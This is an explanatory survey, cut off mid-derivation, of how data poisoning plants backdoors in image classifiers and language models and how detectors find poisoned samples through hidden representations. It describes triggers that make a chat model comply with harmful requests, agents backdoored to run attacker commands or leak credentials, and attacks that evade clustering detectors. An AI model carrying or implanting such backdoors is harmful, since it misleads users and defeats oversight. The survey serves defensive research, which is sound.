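# How poisoned and backdoored training samples are represented inside neural networks, and defences that shape those representations

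## Poisoned data, backdoors and hidden representations

A backdoor is behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a patch on an image, a word, a phrase or a date. Attackers usually install backdoors through data poisoning, in which they alter or insert training examples (poisoned samples) to change what the model learns. Because the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. However, the network's internal representations of inputs with and without the trigger are often quite different, and much of the work on finding and removing backdoors uses this difference.

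### A stop sign and a chat message

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, attacked a detector that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and relabelled the copies "speed limit". The square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants for every input that contains the trigger.

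The attacker adds one such copy to a dataset of 8,612 ordinary photographs. Training adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the copy's false label. Only the yellow square distinguishes the copy from a clean stop sign, so the network learns to rely on the square. After deployment, the detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without poisoned images. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

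*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term dirty-label poisoning for attacks in which the poisoned samples have wrong labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker manipulates the image so that the network represents it misleadingly. Every label stays plausible, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

The procedure is much the same for a chat model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Each poisoned example contains a harmful question, a trigger of three mock Latin words, and an answer that complies. The dataset also contains an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger,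 each followed by a refusal, and some harmless instructions. Training makes each answer more probable given its question, and the trigger separates the harmful questions that get an answer from those that get a refusal.

In one run with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, the finished model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the three-word trigger. It refused 93% of those with a similar but incorrect trigger and all of those with no trigger, so a user who never typed the trigger would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

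### What lies between input and output

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple non-linear function:

a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_{i−1} is the list from the previous layer, w_i and b_i are the weights and constants, and φ is the function. Suppose the numbers (1, 2) enter a layer with two neurons. The neuron with weights 3 and −1 and constant 0.5 gives 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. The other, with weights −1 and 0 and no constant, gives −1. A common φ replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes the layer's output (1.5, 0). These outputs are called activations. An input's hidden representation is the vector of activations it produces at a layer between the network's input and output. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but each input still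 becomes a point in a space, so we can compare inputs by how close their points are.

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector instead of replacing it. If a token's vector is (2, 0, 1), the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, might add (0, 1, 0), and the feed-forward step, which works on each token separately, might add (0.5, 0, −1). The vector is then (2.5, 1, 0). This running sum is called the residual stream. Because successive layers add to the same vector, researchers can directly compare a token's state after layer 10 with its state after layer 11.

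The network converts its final numbers into probabilities, one for each class or possible next token. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labelled answer. If the network gives the poisoned stop sign's label, "speed limit", a probability of 2%, the loss is about 3.9; at 97%, it is about 0.03. A language model's loss is the average of this quantity over tokens. Cross-entropy is an output-level loss because it depends only on the network's output. A representation-level loss is calculated directly from the hidden representations and can, for example, penalise the distance between those of two groups of samples.

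Researchers often use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, to measure how far apart their directions are. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), it is 1 because they point in the same direction and their lengths do not affect the result. It is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3). It is 0 for the perpendicular vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for the opposite vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4).

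A linear probe is a small, separately trained classifier that tests what information can be read from a network's hidden representations. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether the result is above a threshold. For example, if two clean inputs have the representations (1.0, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1), and two triggered inputs have (0.9, 2.1) and (1.1, 1.8), a probe that checks whether the second number is above 1 classifies all four correctly. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but an intervention is needed to determine whether the network uses it.

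In an early study, Gu and colleagues averaged the activations of a backdoored road-sign network's last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that extract visual features) and found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. They then considered a user who downloads the network and retrains its final layers on clean Swedish road signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered signs correctly, so the backdoor had partly survived. When they multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20 before the retraining, accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones. The drop was larger on triggered signs, so the neurons evidently carried a good part of the backdoor's effect.

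Triggers become visible at different depths in different networks. Gu and colleagues found filters devoted to the trigger in the first layer of a simpler network for handwritten digits. They found none in the first layer of the road-sign network, and suggested that this was partly because the signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

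Two measurements recur in nearly every experiment on backdoors. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. In the notation of Abbasi and colleagues, where f is the model, y the correct label and T the operation that adds the trigger:

CA = Pr[f(x) = y]

ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = target class]

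The definitions differ slightly for text. Souly and colleagues count a model as accurate on a clean prompt if it does not show the backdoor behaviour, whether or not its answer is good.

Evaluating a defence requires both clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), because either one is easy to get right alone. Suppose a road-sign detector has a clean accuracy of 90% and an ASR of 90%. Making it label every sign as a warning reduces the ASR to zero, but clean accuracy falls to about a third if the three classes are equally common. Leaving the detector unchanged keeps clean accuracy at 90%, but the ASR also stays at 90%. A chat model that refuses every message also has an ASR of zero.

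Clean accuracy is a very poor indicator of whether a model has a backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of small add-on sets of weights for language models, clean accuracy stayed between 0.945 and 0.968 across all poison counts tested, including those at which the backdoor worked reliably.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models that run commands on a computer, and planted a backdoor that makes them run the attacker's commands. With 32 attempts per prompt, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of triggered prompts, and in 50.9% of individual attempts.

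### How little poison is enough

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data (the text a language model first learns from) assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Extra runs with different dataset sizes and random seeds brought the total to 72 models. Each poisoned document contains up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor is a denial-of-service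 attack that makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

The team measured the gibberish by perplexity, which rises as the tokens of a text become less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents are roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. In the fine-tuning experiments, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also barely changed the number of poisoned examples required to install the chat backdoor.

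The denial-of-service backdoor is about the easiest kind to implant, since producing random tokens requires no skill from the model. Anthropic's summary of the work left open whether the result holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code and bypassing safety training. The team did not test whether this backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They did simulate such training on another backdoor, which switches the model's language from English to German. About 100 corrective examples cut that backdoor's attack success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-Turbo, and similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia, an open research model.

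Later experiments mostly support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varies widely. The adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* needed only about 15 to 23. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model learned to answer Michael in German from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) taught an agent to leak its user's credentials, and saw no success below 750 examples in 161 training runs. In Hu and colleagues' attack, which used a malicious command, 250 pretraining documents had no effect. It seems best to read 250 as the number needed for one simple behaviour.

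The effect of model size is less settled. Hu and colleagues tested models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and found that backdoors survived later training on clean data better in the larger ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while one with 1.3 billion kept under 15%. The two results may not conflict, because Hu and colleagues studied backdoors, whereas this poison shifted a general preference for one named entity over another.

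### What the defender holds

Some defenders, such as a company that trains its own model on collected text or images, have the poisoned data but do not know which samples are poisoned. They can run every training sample through a network and examine the hidden representations, discard suspicious samples and retrain, or change the training loss. How well the inspection works depends on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form distinct clusters in a hidden layer.

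Other defenders, like the user who downloads the road-sign network, have only the finished model's weights and perhaps a small set of clean examples. They have no poisoned samples and don't know the trigger. They may also face a stronger attacker. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an outsider has to keep the share of poison low, typically 5% or less, to escape the model builder's notice, whereas a malicious builder can poison most or all of the data. A defence that works at 5% may therefore not work against such a builder.

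Some developers make behaviour conditional on purpose. One method, inoculation prompting, ties an unwanted trait to a prompt used only in training. The developer knows both the condition and the samples, and the method fails if the behaviour leaks, meaning that it appears when the condition is absent. Attackers' backdoors can leak too. In the runs by Pallakonda and colleagues where the backdoor took hold, 31 of 36 models showed the backdoored behaviour on at most 2% of untriggered prompts when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Clean examples appear to play a large part in confining a behaviour to its condition.

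An intended condition and a planted backdoor both require the network to treat some inputs differently from others, so that difference must exist somewhere in its layers. What structure do these samples have inside the model, and does shaping that structure help to find the behaviour, remove it or limit it to the intended condition?

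## Finding poisoned images by the clusters they form

Two detectors from 2018, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, use a network's hidden layers to find poisoned images, and neither requires trusted clean data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, so that it learns the backdoor, and then compares the hidden representations of samples that share a label. Both methods rely on latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples have distinguishable representations, and both worked very well on the attacks in their original papers. Later tests found some attacks that are easier to detect in earlier layers than in the last hidden layers, and others for which hardly any single layer shows a clear separation.

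### Two clusters under one label

A backdoored road-sign network labels both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a sticker as "speed limit", but it relies on different features for each. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that this difference should be visible in the network's activations.

They poisoned three datasets. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they inverted some pixels in the corner of an image and labelled it as the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0, so every class contained some poisoned images. In LISA, a set of American traffic signs, they repeated Gu and colleagues' attack by adding a Post-it-like square to stop signs. In a set of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

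Activation Clustering records the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample and groups them by label. Distances become less informative in spaces with many dimensions, so the method reduces each sample to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. It then runs k-means with k = 2 on each class. K-means starts with two centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. With the points 1, 2, 9 and 10 and starting centres at 1 and 2, the first round gives the groups {1} and {2, 9, 10}, whose means are 1 and 7. The next round moves 2 into the first group, giving the final groups {1, 2} and {9, 10}.

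With 10% poison in MNIST, Activation Clustering put 99.97% of samples in the correct group. Its F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the poison and raises few false alarms, was 99.96%. The same clustering on raw pixels had 58.6% accuracy and an F1 score of 15.8%, so most of the separation came from the network's features. Activation Clustering made no errors on the traffic signs, with 15% or 33% poison in the class, or on the reviews, with 10%.

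However, k-means divides every class in two, including the clean ones, so the defender needs a rule for deciding which clusters are poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three rules.

The rule that needs the least computation compares the sizes of the two clusters in each class. A class with 15% poison should split roughly 85 to 15, while clean classes tend to split more evenly. This works for most classes, but the clean 4s in MNIST split 70 to 30 and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71 to 29, so a defender could not tell from size alone which of the two was poisoned.

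Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. A point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the other cluster. A point with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75. The clean classes had average scores between 0.07 and 0.11, and the poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but the class of warning signs scored 0.09 with and without poison, so any threshold in that range would miss the poison in that class.

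The most reliable rule was exclusionary reclassification. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the samples in that cluster. If the samples are clean, most should receive their given label. If they are stop signs with stickers, the new network should classify most of them as stop signs, because it has never learned the backdoor. The score is the number of samples that receive their given label divided by the number that receive the most common other label. It was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones, so the suggested threshold of 1 separated them. The drawback is that the defender has to train another network.

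Natural classes also contain subgroups, which could form clusters of their own. To test this, the team merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Activation Clustering still sorted 99.9% of the samples correctly. The poisoned digits lay close to the clean 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from each other, probably because the network was never trained to tell them apart.

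Once defenders have found the poisoned samples, they can remove them and retrain from scratch, or restore their original labels and continue training. On MNIST with 33% poison, continuing with restored labels took 14 epochs (passes through the training samples), compared with 80 for retraining from scratch. Relabelling reduced the error on a mixture of clean and poisoned test images from over 31% in every class to 1.6% or less.

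### One direction of unusual variance

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) ranks the samples in a class by their distance from the class mean along one direction, instead of dividing the class into groups.

Let R(x_i) be the hidden representation of sample x_i, and m the mean of these representations over all samples with the same label. The method subtracts m from each representation and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's top right singular vector, v, is the unit vector along which the samples vary most. Each sample's outlier score is its squared projection on that vector:

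τ_i = ((R(x_i) − m) · v)²

Suppose a class has four clean samples, two at (0, 1) and two at (0, −1), and one poisoned sample at (5, 0). The mean is (1, 0). The samples vary most along the horizontal axis, so v is (1, 0). Each clean sample scores 1, and the poisoned one scores 16.

The defender sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, removes 1.5 times that many from the top of the ranking in each class, and retrains the network from scratch. This discards a lot of clean data because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose. CIFAR-10, the dataset Tran and colleagues used, has ten classes of 5,000 small photographs each. With a limit of 250, the method removes 375 images from every class, or 3,750 in total, at least 3,500 of them clean.

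The team added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In the 16 settings they highlight, the attack success rate was between 74% and 99.9% before removal. Afterwards, it was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%, so losing some clean images did little harm. The method also removed every poisoned car image from a class that combined cats and dogs.

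The method found all the poisoned images in nine of the 16 settings. It did worst with 250 planes labelled as birds, where 57 poisoned images remained, and 250 cars labelled as cats, where 24 remained. Tran and colleagues illustrate both attacks with single-pixel triggers, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also cites the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean representations separate poorly. These two backdoors were also among the least effective, with initial success rates of 74% and 83%. Too few poisoned images remained to reinstall them, and after retraining the rates were 2.0% and 0.2%.

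Like Activation Clustering, the method failed on raw pixels. Simpler statistics of the hidden representations, such as their lengths, also left a large overlap between clean and poisoned images. The method worked best on representations from the network's second-to-last residual unit (a small block of layers).

### How far apart the groups must be

We can calculate how much a poisoned group adds to a class's variance. Let e be the share of poisoned samples in the class and d the distance between the mean of the clean group and the mean of the poisoned group. The mean of the whole class lies on the line between them, at a distance of e·d from the clean mean and (1 − e)·d from the poisoned mean. The average squared distance from the overall mean that results from this gap is

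(1 − e)(e·d)² + e((1 − e)·d)² = e(1 − e)d²

The gap adds this variance only along the line between the two means. For e = 0.05 the extra variance is 0.0475d², so even a small group can dominate the class's variance if it is far enough away.

The published measurements fit this account. For the clean bird class, the three largest singular values are 1,194, 1,116 and 968. With backdoored planes added, they are 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The two largest clean values evidently reappear, slightly higher, in second and third place, below a new, larger value. The same happens when poisoned cars are added to the cat class.

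The formula also gives roughly the right size for the new singular value. The team's plots use 500 poisoned images among 5,500, so e = 1/11. Adding the planes moved the class mean by 6.2, which should equal e·d, so d is about 68 and the extra variance is about 384. A squared singular value is the number of samples times the variance along its direction, so the gap alone would produce a singular value of about 1,450. Ordinary variation along the same direction can account for the rest of the 1,613.

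Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the ranking must work. Suppose that the variance within each group is at most σ² in every direction. They call the groups spectrally separable if there is a threshold distance from the overall mean, measured along v, that less than a share e of the clean samples exceed and less than a share e of the poisoned samples fall short of. A sufficient condition is

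d² ≥ 6σ²/e

For e = 0.05, this gives d² ≥ 120σ², so the means must be about 11 standard deviations apart. The extra variance is then at least 0.0475 × 120σ² = 5.7σ², while the variance in perpendicular directions is at most σ². With less poison, the guarantee requires a larger distance, about 24 standard deviations for e = 0.01.

To see where the 6 comes from, project everything onto v and let p be the gap between the projected means. The clean group is now centred e·p from the overall mean, and the poisoned group (1 − e)·p. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share e of any group lies more than σ/√e from its own mean. A threshold therefore fits between the groups if

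(1 − 2e)p ≥ 2σ/√e

For e = 0.05, p must be at least 9.9σ, so p² must be at least about 98.8σ². The vector v may not point exactly along the line between the means, but because it is the direction of greatest variance, p² is less than d² by at most σ²/(e(1 − e)), or about 21σ². A d² of about 119.8σ², the sum of the two, is therefore large enough, and this is just below the 120σ² in the paper's condition.

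For e = 0.1, the same calculation gives about 74σ², but the paper's condition requires only 60σ². The constant 6 is therefore slightly too small for this argument at the higher poison levels in the team's experiments. This matters little in practice, because the paper describes its constants as somewhat arbitrary, and Chebyshev's inequality covers the worst possible distributions, so real groups can be separable at much smaller distances. The definition is also fairly loose. In a class with 5,000 clean images and e = 0.05, almost 250 clean images may lie beyond the threshold, which is nearly the number of poisoned images.

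Researchers were still tuning Spectral Signatures in 2025, for instance in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies it to models of program code. Other detectors use different statistics. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes SCAn, which uses all classes together to estimate how pose, lighting and similar features vary, then tests whether a class looks like one group with that variation or a mixture of two. SPECTRE (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) estimates each class's mean and covariance in a way that outliers cannot easily distort, then uses these estimates to rescale the features. This amplifies the directions in which the poison deviates, as Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAGE*. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) uses Gram matrices, which contain the products of pairs of activations and can therefore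 reveal unusual combinations of activations that look normal individually.

### Separation that moves between layers

Most of these tests used attacks with a single target class. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) also examined two other kinds. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger moves each image to the next class, so every class contains poison. In an untargeted attack, the poisoned images receive random labels, and the attacker only wants the model to be wrong.

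Hou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned, then plotted the representations of 2,000 images at several depths. They used t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane so that neighbours tend to stay together. With a BadNets trigger, the visible patch introduced by Gu and colleagues, the poisoned images in the all-to-all attack were separate from the clean ones in early and middle layers, such as layers 6 and 10, but much less so in deeper layers. A detector that uses only the last hidden layer would therefore rely on the representations where the separation is weakest. With WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, most layers showed no clear separation in the all-to-all attack.

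These plots are suggestive but not conclusive, because a two-dimensional plot can hide a separation that exists in more dimensions. They also show all ten classes together, whereas Activation Clustering compares only images with the same label. Poisoned images could blend in with the other images across the whole plot and still form their own group within each class.

FLARE, the detector that Hou and colleagues built in response, combines activations from all hidden layers. Each filter in an image network produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. The network's batch normalisation layers keep a running mean and variance for each map. FLARE replaces each activation with the height, at that value, of a bell curve with the map's mean and variance, so unusually large and unusually small activations both become values close to zero.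 It then joins the lowest height from each map, across all layers, into one long vector per image. A trigger that causes an extreme activation anywhere in the network should therefore produce a value close to zero in the vector.

The next steps reduce the vectors to a few dimensions and group them by density. FLARE clusters the whole dataset at once, without using the labels. Because the last layers also separate the clean classes, the algorithm may find a cluster of cats or ships instead of the poisoned images. FLARE therefore drops layers one at a time, starting with the last, until the larger cluster is stable, a step called stable subspace selection. In a test on attacks that include correctly labelled images with trigger-like patterns, this step reduced the share of clean images wrongly flagged from 20.15% to zero.

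FLARE then decides which of its two clusters is poisoned by comparing their stability. The clustering algorithm raises the required density step by step, and a cluster breaks up when its points are too far apart to meet it. Hou and colleagues define a cluster's stability as the density at which it breaks up minus the density at which it first appears, so a cluster that appears at 0.5 and breaks up at 0.9 has a stability of 0.4. FLARE flags the more stable cluster as poisoned, since images that share a trigger should form a tight group, while clean images of different kinds should be more spread out.

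The team tested 22 attacks on CIFAR-10: eight with a single target class, seven all-to-all and seven untargeted. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each detector found in seven of these tests. Blend, the third trigger listed, is a faint pattern laid over the whole image.

| Attack | Activation Clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 99.5% | 100% |
| Blend, one target class | 0% | 100% |
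| WaNet, one target class | 90.4% | 98.1% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 0.04% | 100% |
| WaNet, all-to-all | 0% | 95.8% |
| BadNets, untargeted | 0.7% | 100% |
| WaNet, untargeted | 0.3% | 80.5% |

FLARE found at least 95.7% of the poison in every attack except untargeted WaNet, and never flagged more than 0.3% of the clean images. None of the five rival detectors found more than 35% of the poison in any all-to-all or untargeted attack. Retraining without the flagged images cut the success rate of the all-to-all BadNets attack from 83.4% to 0.8%. WaNet hardly showed in any one layer, but it was mostly detectable once FLARE combined the small anomalies from all of them.

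Activation Clustering's failure on all-to-all attacks is surprising, since the method almost perfectly sorted Chen and colleagues' digits, which were also poisoned with an all-to-all attack. Digits are easier to classify than photographs, which may partly explain the difference. Another likely explanation is that the method separated clean from poisoned images in one class and then discarded the wrong cluster. According to the published rates for the all-to-all tests, it flagged almost none of the poisoned images but about 10% of the clean ones. That is some 4,500 images, about as many as one class contains. A network retrained on the remainder lost nine to ten points of accuracy, about what it would lose if it could no longer recognise one of the ten classes. If this explanation is right, the last hidden layer still contained a usable separation within that class, and the rule for choosing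 between the clusters failed.

FLARE depends on a similar choice, and on its settings. When Hou and colleagues raised the stability threshold from its default of 0.02 to 0.05, the method wrongly flagged about 41% of clean images in the all-to-all BadNets test. With another network, VGG-19, it wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean images in the untargeted test. It worked well when the team reduced the poisoned share of the data from 10% to 2%, and its analysis added only 180 seconds to 1,365 seconds of training. Attackers who know that a defender will look for such clusters can largely remove the separation between poisoned and clean images, although FLARE still found 92.1% of the poisoned images in the one such attack the team tried.

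An outside test by Han and colleagues gave less favourable results. They ran several detectors against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker alters 500 images of the target class. These images make up 10% of the class and 1% of the dataset, which is half the lowest share of the dataset in Hou and colleagues' tests. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 90% to 94% of triggered images. Activation Clustering reduced this to 4% for one attack and left the other three at 89% or more. SPECTRE's results ranged from 12% to 90%. FLARE reduced all four to between 5% and 10%, but the retrained networks classified only 46% to 55% of clean images correctly, compared with about 95% before. This loss is too large to ignore, even though Han and colleagues were testing FLARE as a rival to their own method. They attribute it to the amount of clean data that FLARE discarded.

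Their method, SAGE, starts with 20 images that an expert has confirmed as clean and two confirmed as poisoned. A network trained on a separate dataset converts these and all the other images into vectors, and SAGE removes the images whose vectors are closer, by cosine similarity, to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones. The attacks then succeeded on 13% to 46% of triggered images, and clean accuracy stayed between 93% and 95%. SAGE leaves more of each backdoor in place than FLARE does, but the resulting classifier still works, and the defender no longer has to guess from size or stability which group is poisoned.

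## Why a loss on outputs leaves hidden layers free

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures rely on latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples are separated in a hidden layer. Cross-entropy does not require this separation because it depends only on the network's outputs. If a road-sign network classifies a stop sign bearing a sticker as a speed-limit sign, the loss is the same whether the hidden layer places that image near the real speed-limit signs or far from them. Poisoned and clean samples often separate anyway, so the cause must lie in the data, the architecture or the course of training.

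### Counting the free directions

A classifier's final step computes one number per class, the logit, from the last hidden representation h. For class k the logit is z_k = w_k · h + b_k, where w_k and b_k are the weights and constant for that class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the predicted probabilities. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) both give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities from a ten-class network therefore depend on only nine numbers, the differences between one logit and each of the others.

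ResNet-18, the network in many of these experiments, has 512 activations in its last hidden layer. Changing h by a vector δ leaves the output as it was if all nine differences stay the same:

(w_k − w_10) · δ = 0 for k = 1, …, 9

These are nine linear equations in 512 unknowns, so the solutions form a space of at least 512 − 9 = 503 dimensions. A poisoned sample can lie any distance from the clean ones in these directions without affecting the loss.

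Suppose the last hidden layer has three activations, the weights for "speed limit" are (1, 0, 0), and those for "stop" are (0, 1, 0). The loss then depends only on the first activation minus the second. A clean speed-limit sign at (4, 1, 0) has a difference of 3, which gives "speed limit" a probability of 95.3% and a loss of 0.049. A poisoned stop sign labelled "speed limit" at (4, 1, 9) has the same loss, although it is nine units away from the clean sign.

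The gradient, which determines how training changes the network, has the same limitation. With respect to h, the gradient of the loss is Σ_k (p_k − y_k)w_k, where y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The factors p_k − y_k add up to zero, so the sum contains only differences between class weights. For both signs above, it is (−0.047, 0.047, 0), with no component along the third activation. Cross-entropy therefore does not directly push that activation towards any particular value, although it can still change during training because earlier layers change what feeds into it and the classifier's weights change.

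### Equal outputs from different layers

Hidden layers have another kind of freedom, because one layer can transform its output and the next layer can undo the change. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed this in *Not all solutions are created equal* for two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ gives the same output for every input, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. But the hidden representation changes from W₁x to QW₁x.

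Suppose a clean sample has the hidden representation (3, 0) and a poisoned one (3, 0.1), in a class whose samples vary by about 1 along the first activation. This variation makes the 0.1 gap hard to detect by clustering. If Q multiplies the second activation by 100, the samples lie at (3, 0) and (3, 10), and k-means could easily find the poison. A linear probe could in principle separate the groups before or after the scaling, because its weights can compensate for it. Clustering and Spectral Signatures use distances and variances, so their results can depend on the scaling even though it has no effect on the network's behaviour.

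With a non-linear function between the layers, fewer transformations cancel exactly. Reordering the neurons still cancels, and so does multiplying a neuron's activation by a positive number if the function replaces negative values with zero. The example above therefore applies to ordinary networks too.

Braun and colleagues showed how far this freedom goes using a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy. They constructed a network that solves the task with the lowest possible training error, but whose hidden representations of the items form the outline of an elephant, which is unrelated to the hierarchy.

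Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a general test for which properties of a representation follow from a network's behaviour. Split the network into a part h that computes the representation and a part c that turns it into an output. A property of h follows from the behaviour only if every permitted pair of h and c with the same overall behaviour has that property. The simplest way to fail the test is to append extra information q(x) to the representation and let c ignore it:

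h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)),  c′(u, v) = c(u)

A loss on outputs does not determine whether poisoned and clean samples are separable in latent space if the network has room for an extra activation. Consider a backdoored classifier whose last hidden layer places poisoned and clean target-class samples at the same point. Adding an activation that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise can split them into separate clusters while leaving clean accuracy and attack success rate unchanged. A defender therefore cannot infer from low loss whether a clustering method will work. Sevetlidis concludes that this kind of structure has to come from something else, such as the architecture, an added penalty or a bias in the optimisation.

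### The final state of a language model

In a language model such as Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, there are far more logit differences than activations, because the model has 4,096 activations per token and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If the tokens' output weights are varied enough, the equations have no solution except δ = 0. The model also rescales the final state to a standard size before computing the logits, so the state's length can change without affecting the output, but any change of direction alters some token's probability.

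*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) sets out the corresponding theorem for two models that give every possible next token the same probability after every context. If the vectors for tokens and contexts are varied enough to span the whole space, the final representations of one model are a fixed linear transformation of the other's. This transformation can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the distances between representations can differ between the two models.

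*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to earlier layers, provided the layers that follow neither magnify nor shrink small differences too much. If those later layers shrink the difference between triggered and ordinary inputs almost to nothing, the outputs carry little information about how far apart the inputs were at the earlier layer.

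In Souly and colleagues' chat backdoor, compliant answers and refusals begin differently, so the model's final state just before the answer must depend on the trigger. The loss constrains other positions less. When it is computed only on the answer's tokens, the last layer's output at a token in the middle of the question affects neither the loss nor any later computation, so it can take any value. In earlier layers, the states at the trigger's tokens affect the loss only through what later layers compute from them.

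### Neural collapse

Under the counting argument, poisoned and clean samples with the same label can either lie apart or coincide. A well-known regularity in image classifiers seems to predict that they will coincide.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets. They kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly, running 350 epochs on CIFAR-10. As training continued, the last-layer representations of each class gathered more tightly around the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles to each other. The classifier's weight vectors aligned with these means, and the network in effect chose the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues called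 these changes neural collapse.

The angle follows from a short calculation. Let m₁, …, m_C be the centred class means, scaled to length 1, with the same cosine similarity s between every pair. Because they are centred, they add up to zero, and so does the squared length of their sum:

0 = |m₁ + … + m_C|² = C + C(C − 1)s

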